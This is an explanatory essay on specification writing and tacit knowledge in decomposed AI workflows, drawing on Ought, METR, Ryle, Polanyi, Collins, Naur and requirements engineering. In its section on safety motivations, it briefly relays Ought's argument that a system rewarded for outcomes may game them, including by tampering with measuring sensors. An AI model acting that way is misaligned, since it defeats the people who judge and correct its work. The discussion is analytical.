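# Specification Writing and Tacit Knowledge in Decomposed AI Workflows

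## What a person must write to split a long task into short AI calls

A person who wants AI to do a long task, one that would take a skilled professional hours or days, can organise the work in two ways. In *whole-task delegation*, the person gives the overall goal to an AI agent, which works out the steps itself. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a code editor and act many times in a row without waiting for instructions. In a *decomposed workflow*, the person splits the long task into short AI calls, writes separate instructions for each, and joins the results. A call is a single text request to a model and the model's answer, and nothing carries over to the next call unless somebody passes it on. The person who decides the split and writes the instructions is the *decomposer*.

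Suppose a maker of electric cargo bikes asks an analyst whether it should start selling in the Netherlands. Under whole-task delegation, the analyst writes a page about the client and the question, starts the agent, and later reads a finished report. In a decomposed workflow, the analyst must first decide what parts the report needs. One call estimates how many cargo bikes the Dutch buy, another lists the manufacturers, and a third collects their prices. Others cover dealers, subsidies, safety rules and owners' complaints, and the last two estimate the client's margin and draft the summary. The analyst reads every answer before using it in a later call.

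Some large jobs are easy to split. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the non-profit METR on how long a task AI agents can manage, does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could hand them out to many people at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The cargo-bike report lies between the two. Prices and subsidies have little to do with each other, but the margin estimate depends on nearly everything before it, so the decomposer has to write down whatever the call that makes this estimate needs from the earlier calls.

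### Why some safety researchers prefer the split

Much of the case for decomposed work comes from Ought, a non-profit that built an AI research assistant. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from April 2022, contrasts two kinds of machine learning system. In a process-based system, people understand how the task breaks down and supervise the separate steps of reasoning. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the system end to end and supervise only the final result.

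Ought gave two reasons for preferring process to outcomes. First, for many tasks that matter, such as long-range forecasts or policy decisions, the outcome arrives too late or too rarely to train on, so people can judge the work only by how it was done. The second reason is safety. As a system that developers reward for good-looking results grows more capable, it will find ways to produce them that the developers never wanted, including tampering with the sensors that measure the results. Ought argued that people may avoid this if they understand each component's role and have grounds to think that the component fills it. Its example was a small literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The steps, each of which a reader can inspect, are to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study's population was similar and its risk of bias acceptable,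 discard the studies that fail, and summarise the rest.

An earlier talk, Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), took the idea further. It asked whether complex thinking can be broken into small, meaningful pieces. Each piece would go to a different person, who would see only one question and its attached material and would have perhaps 15 minutes. Because no one works longer than that, no hidden understanding can build up outside the written record. Ought later tried this with human participants. Iterated amplification, a related training scheme, has the same foundation. As *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) points out, it relies on people being able to break a complex task safely into smaller problems that weak AIs can solve independently.

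These arguments are mainly about building and training AI systems, so they apply only partly to the cargo-bike analyst. The analyst sees what goes into each call and what comes out, but not what happens inside, and Ought accepted that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. But the analyst can check the answer after each call, and so can notice that a manufacturer is missing from the second answer before the price, dealer and margin calls rely on it. Ought also conceded that in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones because they worked better. Decomposed workflows therefore have to compete on how much effort they take, and much of that effort is writing.

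### A subtask specification, part by part

A *subtask specification* is a written statement of the goal, inputs, constraints, output form and test of success for one part of the job. The analyst in this invented case might write the following for the call about prices.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the current Dutch list price of every electric cargo bike that the manufacturers in the attached file sell, so that a later step can place our client's bike in the price range. |
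| Inputs | The attached list of manufacturers (name, website, home country). The public websites of these manufacturers and of their Dutch dealers. |
| Constraints | Include only bikes that can carry at least 80 kg of cargo. Use the price for private buyers, including VAT, before any temporary discount. Ignore lease prices. Leave out Manufacturer F. Do not contact dealers or submit forms. |
| Output form | A table with one row per model: manufacturer, model, payload in kg, price in euros, web address, date of access. Spell manufacturers' names as in the attached list. Where you find no price, write "not found"; do not estimate. |
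| Test of success | Every manufacturer on the list except F has at least one row. Every price appears on the page linked in its row. |

Nearly every line settles a choice that the model would otherwise make. Without the words "including VAT", for instance, the table might mix prices with and without tax, and nobody glancing down the column would notice. *Underspecification* means leaving open a choice that matters to the person giving the instructions.

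The constraints probably deserve the most care. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of how agents behave when their instructions are incomplete, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance and that agents seldom asked for clarification about them. It therefore advises people who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the required result, then useful background, though it did not test this advice. It also recommends specifying whether the agent should deliver a diagnosis, a proposed change or a completed change.

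Software specifications contain much the same information under different headings. The GitHub Spec Kit template, which *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used for its experiments, has eight sections: header, user story, acceptance scenarios, edge cases, functional requirements, key entities, success criteria and assumptions. The user story corresponds roughly to the goal in the table above, and the scenarios and success criteria to the test. The assumptions section has no counterpart in the table, and it is awkward to fill in because writers must list things they may not have noticed they were assuming.

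Unlike the other instructions, the one to spell the names as in the attached list is there for a later call, which will match the price table against the dealer table. The match fails if the two tables use different names. An analyst who did the whole report alone would never write this instruction down. An *interface* is what two parts of a job must agree on so that their results fit together.

### Two claims about the writing

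Critics of decomposed workflows make two claims that are easy to confuse. The *share claim* is that writing specifications is most of the human work in a decomposed workflow. The *skill claim* is that the decomposer must be nearly as skilled and informed as someone doing the whole task. Either could be true without the other. A novice might be able to write good specifications but need all day to do it, or the work might take only ten minutes but require an expert.

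The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez wrote in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that handing specifications to a team of agents "only works if it's cheaper to specify the work than to do the work". She had whole software projects in mind and was comparing writing the specification with doing the work. The share claim instead compares writing with the other things a person does in the workflow, such as checking. The difference matters because writing can be a large share of what the person does and still take little effort if the total is small.

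In the skill claim, "skilled and informed" covers both skill and *local knowledge*, meaning facts about one project, firm or client that an outsider lacks however skilled. The price call requires both. An analyst who has done market research before has the skill to exclude temporary discounts for any client, because they distort a comparison. The instruction "Leave out Manufacturer F" depends on local knowledge, because the client is in talks to buy that company and does not want it treated as a rival.

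The professionals METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background on it. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and expects someone already familiar with the project to be faster. METR adds that most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code and *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. Tacit knowledge can be professional skill, such as an eye for a doubtful price, or knowledge of a particular project, such as a sense of what this client will accept.

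If the person splitting the task mainly needs local knowledge, a junior employee of the bike maker could write better specifications than an outside expert, and the model could supply the general expertise. If that person mainly needs skill, the firm has to find an expert. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described both situations. One said that brief instructions suffice where well-defined, state-of-the-art solutions exist for the agent to find. Another, whose risk conditions depended on logs and metrics, had to provide all of that context. The study treats recognising which situation applies as key to breaking down a task well. This seems to support the skill claim, since a novice may be unable to tell a standard problem from an unusual one.

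Ought's talk makes the stronger claim that, in one of its examples, getting the decomposition right is "substantially harder" than solving the task itself. But the task is an unusual one, judging whether one sentence contradicts another while making little use of anyone's native understanding of language. Ought imposed this restriction because it wanted a method that would also work for languages none of the participants knew. The cargo-bike analyst, by contrast, can ask for a list price without defining "price" for the model. The example shows that decomposing a task can be harder than doing it, but it gives little reason to expect this in ordinary office work.

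### The time account

The share claim is about quantities, so it helps to write them out. For a task in *n* parts:

**human time = planning + *n* × (writing + checking) + joining + repair**

Planning is deciding what the parts are, what order they run in and what passes between them. Writing is the minutes spent on each part's specification, and checking is the minutes spent reading what the call returned. Joining is combining the separate results into one piece of work, and repair is any work the decomposer has to redo after something goes wrong.

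In an invented example, the cargo-bike report takes 480 minutes by hand. Splitting it into 12 parts takes 60 minutes of planning, then for each part 15 minutes of writing and 10 of checking, and finally 60 minutes of joining. If nothing needs repair, the total is 60 + 12 × 25 + 60 = 420 minutes, which saves an hour. Planning and writing together take 240 minutes, or 57% of the total, so the share claim holds if both count as specification work. It fails if only writing counts, because writing takes 180 minutes, or 43%. Anyone who reports a share for specification work therefore has to say whether it includes planning.

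The saving is easily lost. If writing takes 20 minutes per part, five more than planned, the total rises to 480 minutes, as long as writing the report by hand. An hour of repair has the same effect. Using more parts can also erase the saving: with the other figures unchanged, 14 parts take 470 minutes and 15 take 495. This is a difficulty for the safety argument for small steps, which is that a person can inspect them, because each additional step adds 25 minutes of writing and checking.

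The example also shows why share and saving should be treated separately. If checking took no time and writing still took 15 minutes per part, the total would fall to 300 minutes, and planning and writing would make up 80% of it. The share claim would look much stronger, and the workflow would also be much more worthwhile.

Letting the model write the specifications is one of two things that could reduce the writing term. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), a study of software projects that start from written specifications, observes that a developer can now draft one in minutes, in conversation with the agent that will implement it, and that the effort that used to put people off may no longer be needed. The analyst would still have to read the twelve drafts and notice that none of them mentions Manufacturer F, which the model could not have known about. This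 review counts toward the writing term, and it may be short or long.

The other is reuse. If the client next asks about Belgium, the analyst can keep the plan and adapt the twelve specifications. If adapting each one takes three minutes, the second report takes 12 × (3 + 10) + 60 = 216 minutes, less than half the time it would take by hand. Estimating the share from a first run alone therefore overstates the burden for recurring work.

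### What the split adds to an ordinary brief

In late 2026, delegating the whole report to an agent is a more natural alternative to splitting it than writing it by hand, but delegation also requires written instructions. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) draws on *requirements engineering*, the discipline of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do, to argue that whoever specifies an agentic system has to decide what the agent should produce, what it may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a human. An analyst who doesn't split the task still has to make these decisions. For example, an agent writing the whole report also needs to know that Manufacturer F is off the list and that it must not contact dealers.

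How long such a brief must be depends on who receives it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how professionals specify long pieces of work, participants wrote prescriptively for an AI and left more open for a human colleague, whom they expected to infer what they left unsaid. But a colleague also needs to be told the goal. Any delegation requires some writing, and it would be unfair to attribute that part to decomposition.

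Say that the brief for the cargo-bike report takes 45 minutes and reviewing the result takes 120 (again, invented figures).

| Minutes | Decomposed workflow | Whole-task delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60 | – |
| Writing | 12 × 15 = 180 | 45 |
| Checking | 12 × 10 = 120 | 120 |
| Joining | 60 | – |
| Repair | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 420 | 165 |

Planning and writing take 240 minutes in the decomposed workflow, but the analyst would have needed 45 of those anyway. The split adds the other 195, and only those count against decomposition as specification labor. Joining accounts for the other 60 minutes of the difference. Most of the added writing is material like the column headings and the spelling rule, which exist because one call has to fit another. The calls also share no memory, so the decomposer has to mention Manufacturer F in every call where it could matter, while a brief mentions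 it only once.

Delegating a whole task involves more than writing a brief and reviewing the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and identified seven stages of supervision: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable assets such as standing instructions. In online discussions, they also found developers who concentrated their effort on planning to make the later stages easier. Delegating the whole task may therefore still take some of the 195 minutes, at a different point in the day.

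Repair is the larger omission. By November 2026, leading agents could finish some tasks that take a human about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). But at OpenAI in October, they completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without human help, up from 13% in March (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*). When the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

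If the cargo-bike agent likewise needed help 65% of the time, delegating the whole task would still take less human time on average unless each failure took more than about 390 minutes to fix, which is most of the time needed to write the report by hand. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from AI research to a market report, and it favors decomposition by assuming that the decomposed workflow never fails. It also assumes that the analyst notices when the agent has failed. An analyst might spend two hours on a polished report without noticing that half its prices exclude VAT, an error that ten minutes with the price table and its links would quite possibly reveal. On these figures, decomposing the task takes 255 extra minutes of human time, which the errors caught by the additional checks have to justify.

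## Why people cannot write down all they know

In the time account, the analyst had 15 minutes to write each subtask specification, as if everything the call needed could be written down. Several philosophers and sociologists have denied that it could. If they are right, more writing time will not make a specification complete, and the reader of the instructions or the person who checks the result has to supply what is missing. Their view is probably the best theoretical support for the skill claim. But most of them had in mind human readers, or computers that could only follow explicit rules, so applying their conclusions to language models requires further argument.

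### Applying a rule takes skill

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued against the view that to act intelligently is first to consider a rule or a truth and then to act on it. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, since people can pick the wrong rule for the situation or misapply the right one. If acting intelligently always required first considering a rule, then considering that rule intelligently would require considering another rule, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Since people do act intelligently, they must be able to exercise some skills without first considering a rule.

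In Ryle's example, a strong chess player tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. The instruction to record prices "before any temporary discount" has the same problem. Whoever follows it has to recognise that "spring offer, while stocks last" is a temporary discount. The analyst can add a line about spring offers, but then somebody has to decide whether a "launch price" counts. Each added line leaves fewer doubtful cases, but some always remain.

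Philosophers still argue over the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the main reply, which starts from Carl Ginet's observation that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without first reciting that this opens the door. On this view, people can use a fact without contemplating it, so the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went on to argue that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that such-and-such is a way to do it. An obvious difficulty is that a non-swimmer can know such a fact and still be unable to swim, as when an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells her that this is a way she could swim. Defenders answer that she doesn't know the fact in the "practical" way a swimmer does, but critics find that notion obscure. The outcome hardly matters to someone writing specifications, since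 both sides agree that the instructor's sentence did not teach her to swim.

Ryle thought written rules were useful in manuals for people who are still learning. He also treated giving advice as a separate skill, requiring the ability to abstract, express and impress, and he allowed that someone might advise well about behaviour without knowing how to behave. This complicates the skill claim, because if people can have one skill without the other, an expert may write a poor specification and a person who could never do the task may write a good one. Ryle offered no evidence on how often either happens.

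### Relying on things without attending to them

The regress explains why the reader of an instruction needs skill, but not why experts have such trouble reporting what they do. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but cannot explain how they do it.

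Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explains this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face (focal awareness) and relies on the shape of the nose and the set of the eyes (subsidiary awareness). People can report what they attend to, but they are unsure about the things they merely rely on, or do not know them at all. If they focus fully on one of these details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole, much as pianists stumble when they start watching their fingers. A list of an expert's cues therefore leaves out how the expert combines them.

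Some clues are easier to recover than others. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* distinguishes marginal clues from subliminal ones. A person could look directly at a marginal clue, such as an object at the corner of the eye, but nobody can experience a subliminal clue, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, in themselves. A patient interviewer might get an expert to report the marginal clues, but questioning will not bring out the subliminal ones.

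Even a correct written account may be no use to the person who needs it. Cycling was one of Polanyi's favourite examples, and he noted in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that riders keep their balance by steering into a curve whose sharpness depends on their speed. For a bicycle that leans by an angle θ at speed *v*, simple mechanics gives

**curvature = *g* × tan θ / *v*²**

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A rider who tips two degrees at 18 km/h must steer a circle of about 73 metres' radius, and at half that speed a circle of about 18 metres. No child has learned to ride from this formula. An engineer who builds a self-balancing bicycle, on the other hand, can make good use of it.

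*The Tacit Dimension* also describes a partial way around the problem. Police had begun to show witnesses a collection of noses, mouths and other features. Witnesses who could not describe a face could put together a fair likeness by choosing among these, even though, as Polanyi points out, they still could not say how they matched the pictures to their memory.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

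In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) found a good case for studying how far written instructions fall short in practice. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he called Origin, had built a new gas laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. The transversely excited atmospheric laser, or TEA laser, sends short electrical pulses across the gas instead of along it, so that it can run at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. Success was also easy to judge, because the laser either worked or did not.

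In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Their written sources were a note in *New Scientist*, an article in *Applied Physics Letters*, preprints, internal reports, and a literature that grew by about thirteen papers a quarter. Nobody Collins spoke to had made a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited, telephoned, or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of information he traced, four involved a person moving for a longer stay. People twice tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

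Collins later gave an example of what the paper left out, in a *Physics Today* Q&A. A builder who has only the circuit diagram naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That makes the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance is too high and the laser does not work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

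Sometimes the instructions were stricter than necessary. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately, which one laboratory found impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. A subtask specification can fail in the same way when the writer adds an unnecessary constraint and the model leaves out good results to satisfy it.

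The study does not isolate the limits of writing, though, because part of the failure was reticence. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of Origin said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also called the field unusually suitable for his argument, since it was too new for anyone to have learned the craft as an apprentice. He mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, which one American group was using to try to build a laser. The group first telephoned the authors about the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

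### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The laser builders might have lacked knowledge that no document could contain, or only knowledge that nobody had thought to write down. Collins spent much of his career separating these possibilities. His first attempt drew on another experiment. Russian physicists had reported that sapphire crystals ring for extraordinarily long after being struck, with a quality factor of up to 400 million. Western laboratories tried for years to confirm this without getting beyond about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team in Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two week-long visits from a Russian colleague.

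Two of the reasons he gives for such delays apply to any written instruction. In *mismatched salience*, the expert doesn't realise that the other person needs to be told something, and the other person doesn't know to ask. In *unrecognised knowledge*, the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters. Mismatched salience is the more likely problem for the cargo-bike analyst, who has known about the takeover talks with Manufacturer F for months and may no longer think of them as something to mention.

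Collins later reduced the reasons to three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). The examples in the last column apply them to the cargo-bike report.

| Kind | Why it is unwritten | Could someone write it down? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Somebody is keeping a secret, or did not realise that others needed to know | Yes, a bit at a time | The client is in talks to buy Manufacturer F |
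| Somatic | It lies in what a human body can do | In principle, though people may be unable to use the description | How a loaded bike handles in a tight turn |
| Collective | It belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part | Not as far as anyone can foresee | How blunt a summary may be before it gives offence |

Most real skills mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge. In his book, Collins analysed the work of a master baker and concluded that machines could take over much of it, but not the judgement of how much a loaf may vary. That judgement is collective because it depends on what other people will accept as a good loaf. He left open whether collective knowledge could ever be explained, but claimed that small steps from what is known now would not be enough.

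In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins conceded that his earlier writings had conflated the three kinds of tacit knowledge, and that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. This weakens the usual reading of the laser study. The existing documents were not enough, but a better one might have been, since the length of a lead is easy to specify once somebody knows that it matters. A practical difficulty remains, because countless things might matter in a new task and the writer has to guess which of them this reader doesn't know.

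### When the programmers leave

Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, doubted that a better document would help. He borrowed Ryle's idea that a person who has a "theory" of something can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In his view the main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads, and the program text and documentation are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could state the criteria for this resemblance, just as nobody could for the resemblance between two faces or tunes.

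His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Group A wrote it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B was highly motivated and had the annotated program text, extensive written design discussions and A's personal advice. Yet in several major cases B did not use facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design. A's members saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

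B had the relevant pages but failed to recognise that they applied, like Ryle's chess player with his memorised maxims.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. The program may still produce useful results, and the loss shows only when somebody wants a change and no one can respond intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem again from scratch. This is a strong conclusion to draw from two cases that he knew first-hand or through people involved, with no comparison group. He also accepted that a new team could build some theory around an old program, but at a high cost and with the risk that it would not match the original theory.

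Naur wrote that a theory has "no inherent division into parts and no inherent ordering". Whoever decomposes a workflow has to impose both, and each call then receives text without the understanding behind it. Like group B, a call can return something that passes its own test and still damages the whole. The dealer call might return a tidy list of Dutch dealers by province when the margin estimate depends on which brands each dealer already stocks. The analyst can reduce this risk with little effort by attaching the overall brief to every call, although group B had the equivalent of an overall brief and still went wrong.

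### Thousands of rules for configuring a computer

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to write down expertise completely enough for a machine to use. They built *expert systems*, which apply large sets of if-then rules, and they collected the rules by interviewing specialists and watching them work. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, identified collecting the rules as the field's critical bottleneck, and the problem became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

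One of the best-documented examples is XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON checked customers' orders for VAX computers, added missing components and worked out how everything fitted together. It had fewer than 800 rules when Digital began using it in 1980, and about 3,300 after four years of extensions. By 1987, when Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen assessed how hard it was to maintain, it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day.

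XCON was nevertheless a success. Digital credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year, so its engineers evidently had put a useful amount of specialist knowledge into rules. The growth in rules does not measure how much the specialists had been unable to explain, because Digital kept releasing new machines and extending XCON to more product lines, and a rule about a new disk drive records a new fact. Whatever its cause, the upkeep was a burden. Anyone who hopes to save time by reusing specifications may face similar work, because prices, products and clients change too, though twelve specifications are far easier to keep current than 6,200 rules.

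### What the reader already has

XCON needed so many rules partly because the computer that ran them had no other information to work from. The economist David Autor generalised the difficulty in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He argued that programmers cannot write a procedure for a task that people perform without knowing how they do it, so computers had taken over routine work and left people the jobs that need judgement, flexibility and common sense. He noted that machine learning might get around this, since a machine could infer from examples what nobody can state as a rule, but he thought its results at the time were uneven.

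Language models have since learned a great deal by that route. Collins's sapphire paper had used speaking well-formed phrases in one's native language as an example of a skill that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Models now do this fluently, although nobody gave them the rules. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges startling improvements in how they handle language and their potential to keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but he complains that ChatGPT gave fabricated answers as fluently as its other answers. The models' fluency does not refute Ryle's and Polanyi's argument that people cannot turn such skills into statements, but it does mean one cannot infer that an AI lacks whatever its user cannot write down.

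Written instructions need to include only what the reader doesn't already know. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) gives the example of an instruction manual, which is useful only to someone who knows what a screw and a screwdriver are. Carlotta Pavese, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, models practical knowledge on computer programs, which break a task into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. On that model, the right level of detail depends on the system. XCON's rules had to specify individual components and connections, whereas instructions for the cargo-bike analyst can stop at "find the current Dutch list price".

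How well this reply holds depends on the kind of knowledge. Somatic knowledge rarely matters in work that consists of reading and writing. But if a report has to assess how a client's bike handles, somebody has to ride it and tell the model how it handled.

The reply is strongest for collective knowledge, where Collins's theory would have predicted the most trouble. Models have learned a great deal of shared practice from text, including what a market report looks like and what counts as a discount. They have learned less of what small groups settle by talking. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, return to a 2014 study of gravitational-wave physicists who decided to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. The physicists relied largely on an understanding built up in conversation with other specialists, which a model trained on the published literature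 would miss. The managers of a bicycle company have unwritten standards too, on a smaller scale. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of such models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to their sources of information. It gives only one example of each kind, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Much of the relational knowledge that one professional forgets to tell another has been written down by someone else, in a textbook or a forum post, and a model may well have learned it there. Local knowledge, the other kind of relational knowledge, may never have been written down, or may be recorded only where no model was trained on it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* groups large models with markets and bureaucracies, which produce incomplete but useful summaries of what many people know. Such a summary is unlikely to preserve a fact about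 one firm, and a more capable model would be no more likely to guess that Manufacturer F should be left out. An agent with access to the client's email might find out, if somebody had mentioned the talks there.

This fits poorly with the skill claim as critics usually state it, because "Leave out Manufacturer F" takes no expertise to write but is easy to forget. Collins observed that two people in a laboratory resolve mismatched salience by watching each other work, because each notices what the other takes for granted. A model could do something similar by asking questions before it starts, but agents in the *AM-Bench* study seldom asked about unclear constraints.

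Unwritten local standards are harder, and the police method is a better guide to them than the specification. An analyst who cannot say how blunt the summary may be can ask for three versions and choose one, and will often recognise a sentence that the client would resent. The analyst can then apply this knowledge by checking the work, without having to write it down. In a decomposed workflow, the analyst can do this twelve times before the report is complete, while whole-task delegation may allow it only once, at the end. The analyst still needs to have the knowledge, however, and someone who joined the firm last week would get much less out of those twelve checks than a colleague who has worked with the client for years.

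## Whether a good enough specification is as much work as the task

Even if the cargo-bike analyst could put everything the price call needs into words, doing so might take as long as looking up the prices. Software engineers have argued about this for decades, since much of their job is turning descriptions of what people want into programs. Most of their arguments concern whole systems, but they also apply to a ten-line instruction because they separate the work of deciding what one wants from the work of writing it down.

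### Deciding before seeing

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1987) divided the difficulties of building software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in working out what data a program needs, how the data relate and what the program should do with them. The accidental ones come from the tools of the day, such as a programming language that makes people spell out details of the machine. Brooks used the distinction to argue that no single invention would soon make programmers ten times as productive. A tool that removes only accidental difficulties could do so only if those difficulties took up at least nine-tenths of the work. If they took up half, removing them all would only double productivity. Brooks believed that the essential difficulties already took up most of the work, but he offered no measurements.

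Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. Clients have rarely thought about a system in the detail that a specification requires. Even a request to make the new system work like the old manual one is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. He thought clients could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended giving them prototypes that perform the main functions and ignore exceptional cases.

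Much of the effort Brooks described isn't writing, so it supports the share claim less than it seems to. An analyst who does the whole report by hand must also decide whether lease prices count. Writing a specification changes the timing of such decisions. Working alone, the analyst can open the third manufacturer's website, see that it sells the battery separately, and decide then whether to add the two prices. Someone writing the price specification has to think of separate batteries before seeing any website, or leave the decision to the model.

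Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, gave seven reasons why no project derives its program from its requirements in an orderly way. The people who commission a system don't know exactly what they want and can't tell the designers everything they know. Designers discover other facts only during the work, and some of these force them to backtrack. Even with all the facts, people cannot take in so much detail at once. The remaining reasons are changes from outside, human error, favourite ideas from earlier projects, and pressure to reuse existing software.

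They advised designers to fake it by following the ideal process as closely as they can and, whenever something changes, rewriting the documents as if the final design had been the plan all along. The analyst can do the same by adding a line about batteries after the first run, so that the Belgian report starts from a better set of specifications. But finished specifications don't show all the work that went into them, so anyone who looks at the twelve and guesses how long they took to write will probably guess too low.

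A few years earlier, Swartout and Balzer's *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) had given two reasons to expect such revisions. The available technology may be unable to deliver what the specification requires, and choices made during implementation may suggest additions that nobody had considered. In the cargo-bike report, several manufacturers might publish no prices, so the analyst would have to accept dealers' prices instead. The price pages might also give delivery times, which the client might like to compare.

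Writing a specification first can still be worth the effort. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that good software had come both from projects that began with a specification and from projects that began with a prototype. They suggested that both approaches worked because the implementation was the second time somebody thought the problem through carefully. When a model does the implementing, the person thinks the problem through only once, apart from any thinking they do while checking the result.

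### Facts that the specification leaves out

A program can follow its specification perfectly and still not do what the client wanted. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explained why in the 1990s, using the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, started from the requirement that nobody enters through a turnstile without paying. The software can't enforce this directly, because it can't make visitors insert coins and receives no signal when somebody walks in. It can only detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore needed facts about the turnstile. Visitors must push the barrier before they can enter, and they can't push it while it is locked. Hydraulic damping delays each entry by at least 750 milliseconds after the push, and at least 10 more pass before the next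 visitor can push. From these facts they derived an instruction the software can carry out: when the barrier is unlocked and there have been as many pushes as coins, lock it within 760 milliseconds.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the general relationship as

**E, S ⊢ R**

where R is the requirement, S is the specification, and E is a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the software does. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together. If the damping wears out, E is no longer true, and a visitor who hasn't paid may get through before the lock closes. The software still does everything in S. Jackson distinguished such failures from programming errors and warned that they can be disastrous.

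The price call depends on unwritten facts too. Suppose the client wants to know how its bike's price would compare with what Dutch buyers pay (R), and the specification requires list prices (S). Meeting S achieves R only if buyers pay roughly the list price (E). If dealers routinely take 15% off the most expensive brands, the call can fully satisfy its specification and the summary will still mislead the client. Comparing the table with the specification would not reveal the error. The analyst has to know how Dutch dealers sell bicycles, or have some reason to ask.

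This favours the skill claim. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise concludes that checking whether requirements are consistent, complete and feasible depends heavily on knowing the domain. But the person who specifies the turnstile needs to understand turnstiles, which is different from being nearly able to write the software. Jackson saw this division of labour as one of the purposes of a specification. People who know the environment can work out S without thinking about the inside of the machine, and programmers can then implement S without knowing E or R. The expertise is harder to divide this way for the cargo-bike report, because knowing about list prices and discounts is a large part of being able to do the research.

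Parnas and Clements were also less confident that the people who know the environment could write the requirements. Ideally users would, but they are rarely equipped to, so developers have to draft the document and users review it. Parnas and Clements wanted a senior designer to specify the interfaces between parts, negotiating with the people building and using each part. A language model can now do much of the drafting, but someone still has to notice when a draft is wrong.

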